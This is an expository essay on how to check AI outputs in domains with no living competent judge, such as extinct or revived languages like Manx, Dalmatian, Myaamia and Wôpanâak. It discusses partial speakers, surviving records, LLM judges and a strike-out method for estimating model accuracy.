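# Checking AI outputs when no competent human judge is left

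## Two ways to run out of competent judges

Evaluating an AI system's output usually requires, at some point, a person who knows the subject. A competent judge is someone who can tell, without outside help, whether an output in a given domain is right, as a French speaker can for a French letter or a tax accountant for a tax return. Most of what language models produce has plenty of such judges, even if their time is expensive. Some of it has none, either because the last of them has died or because no human was ever good enough at the task.

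One way to run out of competent judges is for them to die, as happened with Manx, the Celtic language of the Isle of Man. Ned Maddrell, by most accounts its last native speaker, died in 1974. *110 new languages are coming to Google Translate* (Caswell, 2024) announced that the service would add Manx with the help of a language model called PaLM 2. Anyone can now get a paragraph of Manx from a machine at once, but somebody still has to judge whether it is good Manx.

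Rob Teare, the island's Manx language officer, welcomed the service but told Manx Radio that the results so far were disappointing. Other residents noticed wrong translations too, according to 3FM's *Give AI tool time to learn Manx, says Culture Vannin*, and Culture Vannin, a charity that supports Manx culture, asked them to be patient. A fluent speaker today can catch a plainly wrong word, but subtler cases are harder. If the paragraph contained *s'treisht lhiam* for "I hope", many present-day speakers would let it pass because they use the phrase regularly. But Lewin (2021), in *Continuity and hybridity in language revival*, found it unattested in the traditional language, which generally used an ordinary verb, *treishteil*. Nobody alive can tell by ear whether Maddrell's grandparents would have found the phrase odd.

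### Kinds of speaker, kinds of evidence

A traditional native speaker learned the language in childhood from a community that had always spoken it. A semi-speaker learned a dying language incompletely and usually understands it better than they speak it. Lewin leaves open which of the two Maddrell was. A new speaker learned a revived language from books, recordings, classes or other learners. Everyone who speaks Manx today is a new speaker, including the few who grew up with it at home or went through the immersion primary school, because their parents and teachers were learners themselves. Lewin counts several hundred speakers. *How I Built ASR for Endangered Languages with a Spoken Dictionary* (Bartley and Ragni, 2025) gives a figure of about 2,200, presumably because it defines "speaker" differently.

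Manx is not the only language that people have tried to revive. Pérez Báez and Spence, in *Current perspectives on awakening languages*, cite a global survey in which respondents described efforts to bring back 33 languages that had gone entirely or almost entirely out of use. They call such languages dormant rather than dead because communities have started using them again.

An attested form is a word or construction that occurs in a surviving record made by or from traditional speakers. A reconstruction is an unrecorded form that someone has inferred from related languages, sound laws or spelling. For example, the Irish word *méanar* would lead a linguist to expect a long *e* in the first syllable of its Manx relative *maynrey*, "happy". If no evidence of the spoken Manx word had survived, that long *e* would be a reconstruction. But Lewin can point to traditional speech that has it, so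 it is attested. Many new speakers say a long *a* instead.

### How people normally check a model

The most direct method is to ask people to rate the outputs. *Pronunciation-Supervised Text-to-Speech for Irish (Gaeilge)* (2026) uses machine metrics only for screening and makes no claim about naturalness or dialect authenticity until native listeners have heard the voices. That is possible because Irish still has native listeners to recruit. When a doctoral student built the first AI text-to-speech system for Manx, Isle of Man Today quoted his own assessment that it was "definitely good enough for certain applications", such as screen reading. He may well be right, but no traditional native speaker is left to confirm it.

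Developers can also score outputs against an answer key. The correct answers in the key are called the ground truth, however anyone obtained them. Bartley and Ragni built the first speech recogniser for Manx and tested it by counting the words that differed from a transcript. Their best system got about 15 per cent of the words wrong on carefully spoken recordings. A program can do the counting, but people who understood Manx had to write the transcripts.

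Writing a good answer key takes work. For *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) had experts in business and finance write 160 questions with reference answers, which took roughly an hour per question. They also checked 40 answers that GPT-4 had written for MT-Bench, a widely used test of chatbots, and found that 15 were wrong or inconsistent. One dropped a minus sign, gave a triangle's area as 0 instead of 3, and concluded that it was not a triangle.

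LLM judges are large language models that grade the outputs of other models. They are cheap and fast. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers also use their verdicts as rewards during training, so a judge's mistakes can carry over into the next model. Some LLM judges get an answer key. Others do reference-free evaluation, which means judging an output without a correct answer to compare it with.

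LLM judges mostly shift the need for a competent human from checking outputs to checking the judge. The usual check is to compare the judge's verdicts with those of human annotators, who are themselves unreliable. Feng and colleagues cite agreement between annotators of 66 and 63 per cent on two well-known datasets. They propose a test that needs no human labels and measures only consistency. It checks whether the judge's preference stays the same when the two answers swap places, and whether its preferences form a coherent ranking. Even the best models they tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, had unstable preferences in nearly a quarter of the difficult cases. The test is useful for catching a bad judge, but a judge can be perfectly consistent and wrong every time. Feng and colleagues also still relied on human judgment to show that their consistency scores track accuracy, because they compared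 the scores with benchmarks that include human-annotated ground truth.

A judge given an answer key may not use it. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced the correct answers in four question sets with wrong ones and told the model judges to grade by the answer supplied. On science questions with a random swap, GPT-4o's grading accuracy fell from 98.5 to 49.8 per cent because it kept relying on what it had learned in training. GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 97.6 to 95.3 per cent, so this weakness may be disappearing. It would matter a good deal for a language like Manx, though, where a model may have learned far more from learners' usage than from traditional usage, and the key is there to overrule what it learned.

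Languages with little digital text are also where researchers have checked LLM judges least. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) found that only 33 of 650 papers on LLM judges used one in a multilingual or low-resource setting. In those settings, human validation was often inadequate, and researchers tended to trust the judge too much. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) found that feedback from a judge that lacks the relevant material can be worse than no feedback, and that the damage accumulates.

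### Outlived and exceeded

So ratings, answer keys and LLM judges all depend at some point on a competent judge, but that judge needn't be alive. Two situations that look alike differ for this reason.

Judges may be *outlived*, meaning that competent people once existed but have since died, and somebody wrote down or recorded some of the right answers. *Preservation work aims to make learning the Manx language easier* (Gilbert, 2026) describes a project that transcribed, translated and timestamped old recordings of native Manx speakers. Visitors to the Manx Corpus website can now search the recordings in Manx or English and hear a word from someone who grew up with it. These speakers knew more than the recordings hold, and nobody can ask them a follow-up question.

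Past periods of a living language can also lack competent judges. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of whether models can write like English speakers of 1831 to 1930. Living people, including experts on the period, cannot reliably do that, so nearly all the correct answers come from 187 texts of the time.

A model may also *exceed* its judges by doing something that no person has ever been able to do or to assess unaided. No archive of right answers exists in this case, because nobody ever had them to record. This worry motivates scalable oversight, a set of methods meant to let people supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Using a weaker AI model as the judge doesn't obviously help, because Krumdick and colleagues expect its verdicts to become less informative as the gap between it and the model it judges widens.

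An outlived domain has a set of genuine answers that can grow only if someone finds more old records. An exceeded domain starts with no answers, but new ones may keep arriving, as when a forecast's outcome becomes known or a new alloy is tested. A domain can also gradually become outlived while everyone is still alive, as experts retire or let their skills lapse.

Some questions fit neither description because they have no right answer yet. Traditional Manx had no settled way to talk about speech recognition software, so there is no earlier usage to recover, and greater ability wouldn't reveal a correct one. Present-day speakers have to decide, and the Isle of Man has a translation and terminology committee, Coonceil ny Gaelgey, for this.

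### The pessimistic argument

With no judge alive, a gloomy conclusion seems to follow:

1. Only someone able to produce a good output can check one.
2. No such person is alive.
3. So nobody can check the output.

The argument is valid. Premise 2 is true of exceeded domains by definition. It holds for Manx if "good" Manx means what a traditional native speaker would have accepted. If it means whatever today's fluent speakers accept, there are plenty of judges and the problem disappears, but there are also no grounds for objecting to *s'treisht lhiam*.

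Premise 1 is the weak one, though some evidence supports it. Krumdick and colleagues measured how well LLM judges agreed with human annotators, separating the questions each judge could answer itself from those it couldn't. Without an answer key, GPT-4o's agreement score was 0.46 on the questions it could answer and 0.21 on the rest.

Recognising a good answer is often easier than producing one. A finished sudoku takes a minute to check and much longer to solve. To test this for historical prose, Underwood and colleagues took answers that had scored badly, paired each with a genuine answer from the period, and asked the model that had written the bad one to choose between them. The reasoning models (models that work through intermediate steps before answering) each picked the genuine text in 71 to 84 per cent of cases, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Yet none of them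 could write period prose that passed for the real thing. Research from 2024 had suggested that models were better at generating than at understanding. Underwood and colleagues aren't sure whether reasoning models have changed the balance or whether historical imitation is unusually easy to criticise.

Their result refutes the claim that only someone who can produce good work can check it, but it doesn't show that anyone can judge a paragraph on its own, because the models were given the genuine passage too. In earlier work, the same group found that human readers could tell authentic passages from imitations side by side, but not necessarily when they saw one alone. A new paragraph of Manx has no genuine version to compare it with.

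Premise 1 also overlooks the help a person can get when checking an output. A competent judge is by definition someone who works without outside help, so if no such judge is left, it follows only that nobody can check the output *unaided*. The argument's conclusion is a much larger claim. Help can make a large difference. In Krumdick and colleagues' experiment, a human-written answer raised GPT-4o's agreement score from 0.21 to 0.67 on the questions it had got wrong. Someone who couldn't write a sentence of Manx can still search the Corpus for "hope" and see how the old speakers expressed it. In exceeded domains, later events can show whether a prediction was right, and a computer can check a formal proof even if no mathematician could have found it.

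### Three questions for any substitute

Aids like these are good for very different things. The useful questions about each one are what it can certify, what it leaves unchecked, and how we would find out if it was wrong. Asking whether it "works" is too vague to be much use.

Grading against an answer key is a good trial run for this problem. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) examined 624 answers that judges had marked right or wrong using only a list of reference answers. The judges were too lenient 5 times and too strict 66 times, mostly because the list was incomplete. An answer that matches the key is therefore very probably right, but when an answer doesn't match, the key is often just incomplete. In 26 cases, the labels derived from the key were "incorrect" but human annotators found the facts right. Judges with only the key gave these answers average scores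 of about 0.3, while judges that also had relevant facts gave 0.65 to 0.78. Similarly, a Manx phrase that appears nowhere in the Corpus may be a learner's invention, or something Maddrell's neighbours said every day when nobody was recording.

The third question is the hardest. The triangle error in MT-Bench was found because many people can calculate the area of a triangle. An equally large mistake in a Manx transcript could go unnoticed for decades, causing good answers to be marked wrong.

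## Partial speakers as judges

When the last fluent speakers of a language die, they usually leave behind people who partly know it, such as a daughter who always answered in English or a grandson who could follow a conversation but not join in. These partial speakers may be the best judges still available, but whether they are competent enough depends on what they have to judge.

### The fishing villages of East Sutherland

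Much of what linguists know about partial speakers goes back to Nancy Dorian, an American linguist who went to the east coast of Sutherland, in the Scottish Highlands, in 1963 to study the sounds of the local Gaelic. In a talk many years later, *Using a Private-Sphere Language for a Public-Sphere Purpose* (Dorian, 2006), she recalled finding about 200 people who still spoke it, in three fishing villages whose inhabitants descended from evicted tenant farmers. Nobody wrote the dialect, which varied from village to village, and the Gaelic of the Bible and the schoolbooks was too different to serve as a model. The speakers were therefore the only authority when people disagreed about a form.

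Dialect surveyors traditionally looked for elderly countrymen who had never moved away, because they thought their speech was the least contaminated. Ó hIfearnáin (2015) criticises this habit in *Sociolinguistic vitality of Manx after extreme language shift*. Dorian also tested younger people whose Gaelic was shaky. An obituary by Argenter (2026), *En memòria de Nancy C. Dorian (1936-2024)*, lists the groups she identified: older fluent speakers, younger fluent speakers, people who had once been fluent, and semi-speakers. The semi-speakers hardly used their Gaelic, but they knew enough for their elders to count them as members of the group. Dorian compared the villagers' opinions about who was a semi-speaker with test results, and the two agreed.

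One of her tests concerned lenition, a change that Gaelic grammar makes to the first consonant of a word. The local word for "warm" starts with a *p*-like sound on its own, but with a *v* after the word for "very". Many verbs form their past tense with a similar change. Dorian asked seven semi-speakers to translate sentences that called for 91 such past tenses in total. They produced 85 and left out the consonant change in 9 of those, or about one in ten. They avoided the other six, for instance by choosing a different construction. Five of the seven also switched between the changed and unchanged consonant, and for four of them self-correction couldn't explain all the switching. One woman treated the word for "cow" as masculine and even added a masculine ending to it.

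Most of these people had spoken far better Gaelic as small children, and a few had spoken almost nothing else until they started school.

Argenter points out that the dialect was losing its genitive, which English has, while keeping its vocative, a form for addressing someone, which English lacks. So semi-speakers don't simply lose whatever English lacks. He suggests that they kept the vocative because they spent a lot of time with the older women of the villages, who often used first names and endearments. If he is right, what a partial speaker knows depends heavily on whom they listened to, and comparing the two grammars won't predict it. Gaps can also come in clusters. Adger (2017), in *Structure, use, and syntactic ecology in language obsolescence*, reanalysed some of Dorian's data and argued that several seemingly unrelated constructions disappeared together for a common reason.

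In *Making do with less*, Dorian (1986) reported that even fully fluent speakers had self-conscious difficulty with five structures, while the weakest speakers did better with conjunctions than she would have expected. So a person can judge most of a language competently and still be unsure about parts of it.

*Defining the Speech Community* (2009), an anonymous summary of a 1982 chapter by Dorian, says that the low-proficiency speakers understood everything, including jokes, even though some almost never spoke Gaelic. They also picked up social cues that Dorian, by then a fluent speaker, often missed. One woman thought she was fairly fluent until the tests showed otherwise. Nobody had ever treated her as an outsider, so she had little reason to doubt it.

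### Which verdicts to trust

Someone who gets all the jokes may still be unable to tell good Gaelic from bad. People can follow a conversation without noticing every mistake in it, because they work out the meaning from context.

The clearest evidence on this comes from *Comprehension of Labrador Inuttitut functional morphology by receptive bilinguals* (Sherkina-Lieber, 2011), a study in Labrador, Canada, of 17 people who said they understood this Inuit dialect fluently but spoke little or none of it. They could reliably tell past from future. But Inuttitut also has endings that show how far away in time an event is, for instance whether it happened today or on some other day, and the participants did not know these distinctions. If a sentence used the wrong one of these endings, such a listener would understand it and have no reason to object.

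In a related study, *Grammar without speech production* (Sherkina-Lieber, Perez-Leroux and Johns, 2011), such listeners judged sentences directly. They were still sensitive to grammatical violations, but less so than fluent speakers.

A second problem is the "yes-bias", a reluctance to reject bad sentences, which Colina Fortuny, D'Alessandro and Parafita Couto (2026) discuss in *Collecting data in understudied language varieties*. Linguists have found it among second-language learners and among heritage speakers, who grew up with a minority language at home and became dominant in another. People may defer to the researcher, be used to hearing all kinds of variation, or doubt their own grasp of the norm. They may even accept sentences they would never say themselves.

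Suppose a partial speaker approves 95 per cent of genuine sentences and 60 per cent of faulty ones. These figures are invented, but the pattern is realistic. If this person approves a sentence, the odds that it is genuine rise by a factor of 95/60, or about 1.6. If they reject it, the odds that it is faulty rise by a factor of 40/5, or 8, so their rejection is much stronger evidence than their approval.

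That holds for ordinary words and everyday grammar, where the speaker knows what should have been there. It fails for rare constructions, because someone who never learned a construction may reject it half the time even when it is genuine. The factor for a rejection then becomes 40/50, so the speaker is slightly more likely to reject a genuine sentence than a faulty one. A rejection is therefore trustworthy only when the speaker supplies a replacement, as in "that's the wrong word, we said such-and-such". The replacement shows that the speaker is drawing on memory and not just reacting to something unfamiliar.

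Colina Fortuny and colleagues tried to avoid the yes-bias by playing sentences to heritage speakers of Catalan in Germany and the Netherlands and asking them to repeat each one, correcting it if it was wrong. To repeat a long sentence, people have to rebuild it with their own grammar, so they may repair a mistake they would have been too polite to point out. The responses differed from what judgment tasks had led linguists to expect. But the study had only nine heritage speakers, and the researchers call it a starting point.

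### Tuone Udaina and the end of Dalmatian

Sometimes only one partial speaker is left. Dalmatian was a Romance language of the eastern Adriatic coast, and its last known speaker was Tuone Udaina (Antonio Udina in Italian), who lived on the island of Krk. In 1897 the linguist Matteo Bartoli interviewed him and wrote down some 2,800 words, along with stories and memories of his life. Udaina died in an explosion the following year. Bartoli's book, *Das Dalmatische*, came out in German in 1906 and is still the main source for the dialect of Krk.

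Udaina was a strange witness. Dalmatian wasn't his first language, and he picked it up largely by listening to his parents' private conversations. He spoke Venetian in daily life. When Bartoli arrived, Udaina hadn't used Dalmatian for almost twenty years, was hard of hearing, and had no teeth.

Each of these facts weakens a different part of the evidence. It is hard to make a clean *s* or *f* without teeth, so Bartoli's spelling of those sounds may reflect Udaina's missing teeth more than the language. The deafness is a worse problem, because a linguist usually checks a transcription by saying the word back and asking whether it sounds right, and that check is unreliable with someone who can't hear well. The years of Venetian could have affected his vowels and grammar. When a form looks Venetian, there is often no way to tell whether Dalmatian speakers had borrowed it centuries earlier or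 Udaina supplied it himself when his memory failed.

Udaina's vocabulary is much better supported. His word for "eight" was *guapto*. The Venetian word is *oto*, with no *p*, but Romanian has *opt*, and all three come from Latin *octo*. Udaina lived on Krk and knew no Romanian, so he is unlikely to have invented the *p*. Bartoli could also use material collected by earlier investigators, notably Antonio Ive in the 1880s. A word that another islander also gave is more reliable than one recorded only from Udaina.

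Other fieldworkers have made this kind of comparison a rule. Ó hIfearnáin reports that Arveiller, who studied the Romance language of Monaco in 1943, relied only on information that several speakers had given him, because he worried that any one speaker might adapt French or Italian words. Bartoli could not go back and check most of what he wrote down this way.

### Ned Maddrell and the last stage of Manx

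Manx had more remaining speakers, and they were recorded with better equipment. The Norwegian linguist Carl Marstrander recorded speakers between 1929 and 1933, the Irish Folklore Commission followed in the late 1940s, and Manx enthusiasts also made many recordings. From the 1930s, enthusiasts sought out the remaining speakers and learned from them in person. Ned Maddrell, born in 1878, outlived the others, and learners could still ask him questions decades after the first recordings.

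The dates give Lewin grounds to doubt that Maddrell was a full native speaker. Manx was already dying as a community language by the middle of the nineteenth century, a generation before Maddrell was born. By the usual account, he learned it from an elderly great-aunt who spoke little English. In *Scholarship and Language Revival*, Lewin (2017) accepts that Maddrell acquired traditional Manx in childhood. But he thinks the last people who grew up in largely Manx-speaking communities and spoke Manx better than English must have died in the early twentieth century. If so, Maddrell learned Manx as a child but did not grow up among many other children who spoke it.

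There may have been outside influence later as well. People who knew Maddrell told Ó hIfearnáin that he enjoyed meeting speakers of Irish and Scottish Gaelic and comparing words with them. They wondered whether these conversations had affected how the last speakers talked.

Dorian could recognise a semi-speaker because fluent speakers lived nearby, and she could ask both groups for the same sentence and compare. Nobody can do that for Maddrell. If he leaves out a consonant change, the gap might be his own, or the whole community might have dropped that change by 1850. Once the fluent speakers are gone, it is very hard to tell a semi-speaker from a native speaker of a simpler language.

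Older texts help to some extent. Clergymen translated the whole Bible into Manx in the eighteenth century, when many people spoke only Manx, so any feature of Maddrell's speech that also appears there isn't a symptom of the language's last years. Ó hIfearnáin argues that many features criticised as decay were apparently acceptable in Manx as early as the seventeenth-century translation of the Prayer Book, and that some may come from medieval contact with Norse. He is replying to critics who were quick to see decay, such as the Irish scholar T. F. O'Rahilly, who wrote in 1932 that Manx "hardly deserved to live" because English had supposedly ruined its syntax.

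Using the last speakers as the standard is a choice, and the people who knew them best did not all make it. Douglas Fargher, who compiled the most widely used English–Manx dictionary, was Maddrell's cousin and had learned Manx from the old speakers. He wrote affectionately about them in his preface, but it "appalled" him to hear them use English versions of Gaelic place names. Although he had living speakers as judges, he overruled them on some points, deliberately restoring mutations and genders that had disappeared before the last of them died. More recently, *Constructing "Traditional Manx"* (2025), a study based on interviews with present-day speakers, finds growing support for the native speakers' usage, partly because people want a clearer model than the varied Manx they hear around them.

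A machine translation's marks depend on which standard the checker uses. A Manx sentence containing an English place name may be right by the habits of the recorded speakers and wrong by Fargher's dictionary. A mutation that Fargher restored might be correct by the dictionary and the Bible but odd by the recordings. Averaging these verdicts would be a mistake, because each applies a different standard.

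Ó hIfearnáin objects to grading people as native speakers, semi-speakers and so on, which he sees as a hunt for "tainted" speakers. He prefers to think of a range of practices within a community. His objection is a good one if the issue is who gets to call themselves a Manx speaker. It has less force when someone wants to use a particular person's speech as evidence for how people talked in 1800. In that case, asking how the person learned the language is not an insult, and the answer matters a lot.

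### Experts who only strike things out

If a partial judge's "no" is worth more than their "yes", it makes sense to build an evaluation out of rejections. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) do this for AI systems in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026. Their example is a cardiologist who can't say what disease a patient has but can say that it isn't cardiovascular. They expect that on very hard problems no single expert will be able to certify the right answer, but many narrow experts will still be able to rule something out. They call such a verdict a complementary label, referred to here as a "strike-out".

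The method needs multiple-choice questions in which each of the K options belongs to some specialist's field. For every question, the organisers pick one specialist at random and ask whether the answer is the option in that person's field. The specialist either confirms that option as the correct answer or rules it out. The organisers then measure how often the model under test chose an option that a specialist had ruled out.

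That rate is enough to estimate the model's accuracy, A, as long as the struck-out option is equally likely to be any of the K − 1 wrong ones:

- With probability A the model is right, and it never picks the struck-out option.
- With probability 1 − A the model is wrong and has picked one of the K − 1 wrong options. The chance that this is the struck-out one is 1/(K − 1).

So the rate r at which the model picks struck-out options is (1 − A)/(K − 1). Rearranging gives

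**A = 1 − (K − 1) × r**

With four options, a strike-out catches on average one mistake in three, so if the model picks the struck-out option on 8 per cent of questions, its accuracy is 1 − 3 × 0.08, or 76 per cent. Yin and colleagues write the accuracy as A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2), where K is the number of options and q is the share of questions on which the model *avoids* the struck-out option. Here q is 0.92, and 3 × 0.92 − 2 is again 0.76.

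Strike-outs give a less precise estimate than ordinary correct answers. For a model with a true accuracy of 76 per cent, the estimate would have a standard deviation of about 2.5 percentage points with 300 ordinary correct answers and 4.7 points with 300 strike-outs. To match the precision of the ordinary answers, the organisers would need about 3.6 times as many strike-outs, and this multiple grows with the number of options.

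Yin and colleagues tested the formula on four standard question sets, using small OpenAI models. Each estimate below is the average of three runs of 300 strike-outs each (120 for GPQA). The last column gives the standard deviation between runs.

| Question set | Options | Accuracy by full answer key | Estimate from strike-outs | Spread between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (medical licensing) | 4 | 92.7% | 92.7% | 1.5 |
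| GPQA (graduate science) | 4 | 59.5% | 59.2% | 3.8 |
| MATH, direct answers | 5 | 44.2% | 48.4% | 10.8 |
| MATH, with written reasoning | 5 | 83.9% | 80.4% | 2.8 |
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 10 | 78.0% | 77.0% | 12.5 |

The averages are close, but with a spread of 12.5 points, you can't learn much from a single run on MMLU-Pro. The method works better as a supplement to correct answers. When Yin and colleagues combined a limited number of correct answers with a larger number of strike-outs, giving more weight to whichever was more precise, the average distance from the full-key result was 1.4 points, compared with 1.9 for the correct answers alone.

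They also ran tests that look more like real specialisation. On abstracts of medical papers sorted by type of disease, strike-outs gave 68.8 per cent and ordinary answers 70.4. On Japanese financial reports sorted into 16 industries, strike-outs gave 10.8 per cent and ordinary answers 19.4, though both figures were very noisy. The results were closer on a larger version of the financial set, with 26.6 per cent for strike-outs and 21.7 for ordinary answers.

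In these experiments, a program with the answer key generated the strike-outs, and no cardiologist or industry analyst took part. The results therefore confirm the algebra and show how noisy the estimates are, but they can't show whether real specialists would behave as the formula requires.

Strike-outs can also guide the design of a system. Yin and colleagues gave them as feedback to two programs that search for good ways of chaining model calls, and the resulting systems beat hand-designed ones on three question sets. This is encouraging, but they tried both the raw avoidance rate and the corrected accuracy as the feedback score and reported whichever did better. On GPQA, one of the programs reached 47.2 per cent with the raw rate and 42.4 with the corrected one. They attribute the gap to extra noise in the corrected score, but the correction only rescales the raw rate, so it can't change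 which of two candidates ranks higher on the same questions. The gap more likely comes from luck or from how the search program handles the size of the numbers.

### When experts strike out only the obvious

The weak point is the assumption that each wrong option is equally likely to be struck out. Yin and colleagues warn that asking people for the "most plausible wrong option" would break this assumption. Left to themselves, experts seem more likely to strike out a plainly absurd option, because they are sure it is wrong.

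Let s be the chance that, when the model is wrong, it has picked the struck-out option. The formula holds only if s is 1/(K − 1), which is one in three for four options. If experts strike out only absurd options, and the model rarely picks those, s might be one in ten. For the model with a true accuracy of 76 per cent, r is then 0.24 × 0.1, or 2.4 per cent, and the formula gives 92.8 per cent. For a model that is right only 40 per cent of the time, it gives 82 per cent. If models never pick an absurd option, r is zero and the formula gives 100 per cent for every model.

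So the error is largest for the worst models, and a real gap of 36 points between two models shrinks to about 11. Collecting more strike-outs doesn't help, because the estimate converges on the wrong number. If experts did strike out the most tempting mistakes, with s at 0.6, the 76 per cent model would be estimated at 57 per cent, which is also wrong but errs on the side of caution.

Mistaken strike-outs also make scores less accurate. If 2 per cent of strike-outs remove the correct answer, a perfect model scores 94 per cent with four options and 70 per cent with 16.

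Yin and colleagues propose choosing the option at random, but this solves the main problem only if the specialists always answer. A specialist who says "not sure" about every plausible option and "no" to every implausible one brings the bias back. One who is biased towards "yes" would add wrong answers to the data, because the method records each "yes" as a correct answer. The method also assumes that the right answer is on the list and in some specialist's field. If a patient had a disease that no one had yet described, every specialist could truthfully say no.

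A semi-speaker would probably make the same kind of choice as the cautious specialist. Given four versions of a sentence, she would reject the one with a ridiculous word. She would very likely be right, and her judgment would be useful to anyone compiling a dictionary. But a decent language model would seldom have chosen that version, so scoring the model on how often it avoids the versions she rejects would make it look much better than it is.

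A linguist could measure how bad the problem is by taking sentences from old recordings of fluent speakers, writing three faulty versions of each, and having both the semi-speaker and the model go through them. Because the linguist knows the original, the linguist can pick out the model's wrong answers and count how many of them the semi-speaker had struck out. If the share is well below one in three, the formula will overstate the model's accuracy on new sentences of the same kind.

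## Surviving records as an answer key

A linguist who tests a semi-speaker on sentences from old recordings is using the recordings as an answer key. For some languages, neither semi-speakers nor usable recordings remain, so written documents are the only answer key. People have still brought two such North American languages, Myaamia and Wôpanâak, back into use.

### Myaamia

The Miami people lived around the southern Great Lakes until the US government forced most of them west, first to Kansas in 1846 and later to what is now Oklahoma. By the mid-twentieth century, their language, Myaamia, had few if any fluent speakers. In 1988, David Costa, then a graduate student, went looking for material on the language and, according to Smithsonian magazine's *How to Resurrect a Lost Language*, found thousands of manuscript pages. His dissertation appeared while Daryl Baldwin, a member of the tribe,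 was trying to teach his children the language from word lists taped around the house.

Baldwin, Costa and Troy (2016), in *Myaamiaataweenki eekincikoonihkiinki eeyoonki aapisaataweenki*, describe mostly unpublished documents that span almost 250 years. French Jesuit missionaries compiled three dictionaries between the 1690s and the 1720s, when whole communities spoke only the language being recorded. Albert Gatschet, a linguist, took extensive notes from the 1890s, and Jacob Dunn, an Indianapolis lawyer, then collected words for more than ten years. Truman Michelson, who came closest to being a trained specialist, spent only one week with fluent speakers, in 1916.

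The people who heard the most fluent Myaamia speakers were mostly the least accurate at writing the language down, and speakers were less fluent by the time trained linguists arrived. Baldwin and colleagues therefore take none of the material at face value. For instance, the Jesuits never marked vowel length, which is the only difference between *meenaani*, "I drink", and *meenani*, "you drink". They also seldom marked preaspiration, a puff of breath before a consonant that can distinguish words.

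To determine a word's form, the team compares all its spellings with each other and then with related languages. The Jesuits wrote the word for "not" as *m8tchi*, with an 8 for the vowel. Gatschet's spelling has an *h* before the consonant, which points to preaspiration, and Michelson's has a mark for a long vowel. The related languages Meskwaki and Shawnee have similar words. Together, the spellings and related words support *moohci*. The word is attested, but its exact pronunciation is inferred.

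Meanings need the same care. The Jesuits translated *moohci* as "only" and "even", and the Meskwaki and Shawnee words also mean "even", but every source from the late 1700s onwards gives "no" or "not". LeBoullenger, one of the missionaries, translated another word as "little mouse", but judging by later records, it means "chipmunk". The team's database keeps the original spellings and translations beside the corrected ones, so anyone who doubts a correction can check it.

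Even a record this large has gaps. Costa told Smithsonian magazine that it contains a huge number of plant names but no word for poison ivy, possibly because the plant was rarer before people disturbed so much land. Related languages can help fill gaps, but he warns that relying on them too heavily risks making Myaamia look more like them than it was. People now speak Myaamia to each other again, and Costa doesn't know whether it is the same language their ancestors spoke 200 years ago.

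### Wôpanâak

Wôpanâak, the language of the Wampanoag people of eastern Massachusetts, stopped being spoken in the 1860s. Jessie Little Doe Baird, a member of the Mashpee Wampanoag Tribe, began a project to revive it in 1993. She later studied with the linguist Kenneth Hale at MIT, where she wrote her thesis, *An introduction to Wampanoag grammar* (Fermino, 2000), under the name she then used. Constantine reports in *Language Reclamation* that the project now has a dictionary of over 9,000 words and that Baird's daughter grew up speaking the language.

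The largest source is a Bible of 1663, which the English missionary John Eliot produced with Wampanoag helpers. He also wrote a grammar. The Wampanoag left wills, deeds, letters and petitions, and Constantine notes that these contain words for kinship and land that the missionary texts could never have supplied. These documents are also better evidence because Wampanoag speakers wrote them. Eliot was a learner, so an odd sentence in his Bible might be his own mistake.

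None of these documents consistently marks which syllable of a word is stressed. Eliot wrote in his grammar that stress was important but mostly did not mark it. Richards, in *Reconstructing Stress in Wôpanâak*, used the Psalms in Eliot's Bible to infer it. They appear there twice, once in prose and once in verse for singing. The English psalms of the time put a beat on every second syllable, and Richards assumed that the Wôpanâak verse did too.

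He couldn't simply read the stresses off the beats, because Eliot was a careless versifier. The word *matta*, "not", has the beat on its first syllable in one line and on its second syllable four lines later. So Richards looked for places where the verse departs from the prose word order and neither rhyme nor line length can explain why. In Psalm 22, "my hands and my feet" becomes "my feet and my hands". The beats, in bold, fall as follows:

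- Verse order: nu-**ssee**-tash **kah** nu-**nnut**-che-**gash**
- Prose order: nu-**nnut**-che-**gash** kah **nu**-ssee-**tash**

"My hands" (*nunnutchegash*) has beats on the same syllables in either order. "My feet" (*nusseetash*) has a beat on its second syllable in the verse order, but on its first and third in the prose order. If Eliot changed the order to improve the rhythm, the stress in *nusseetash* belongs on the second syllable.

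Richards found 208 lines where a change affected the beats of just one word. In 25 of these the word had only short vowels, and in 21 of the 25 the change put the beat on even-numbered syllables. If Eliot had been shuffling words at random, a result that lopsided would turn up about once in 2,200 tries. But Richards also found 101 lines that Eliot rearranged for no apparent reason. Eight further lines go against the rule, all with *matta*, which Richards treats as an exception. This seems fair, since only one word is involved and his final rules closely resemble those of Lenape, a related language. The method supports a general rule much better than it settles the stress of any particular word.

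Researchers can sometimes test the person who wrote the record. George Augustus Robinson, a colonial official who rounded up Aboriginal Tasmanians for removal, also wrote down more of their languages than anyone else. Constantine describes how researchers compared Robinson's notes on mainland Australian languages with other people's notes and with sound recordings to find out which sounds he couldn't hear. They now keep this profile beside every word they take from him. Repeated entries by one recorder are a weaker check. Joseph Milligan, a surgeon, wrote down *yah! tahwattya* five times, with translations including "cough" and "greeting". People have since used it as a greeting, but it probably meant something like "Hello, I'm sick."

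### What a gap in the record means

A short record can easily miss a word that people really used. If a word occurred once in every 100,000 words, scattered evenly, a surviving record of 50,000 words would miss it about 60 per cent of the time, while a record of 500,000 words would miss it less than 1 per cent of the time. Real words cluster by subject, which makes misses more likely. For example, a Bible mentions shepherds often but contains little household conversation, however long it is.

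A recorded word can also be hard to find. LeBoullenger's dictionary contains *alaamatayi*, "in the womb", but he filed it under the French word for "before" because he had translated it as "before being born". Until the dictionary became searchable, someone looking under "womb" would have concluded that the word was missing.

The absence of a form from the record is some evidence that speakers didn't use it, if they had many chances to and kept choosing another. Suppose the old Manx texts express "I hope" 60 times (an invented figure) and never with *s'treisht lhiam*. If traditional speakers had used that phrase even one time in twenty, the chance of it appearing in none of those 60 places would be under 5 per cent. How often the meaning came up therefore matters much more than the total size of the record.

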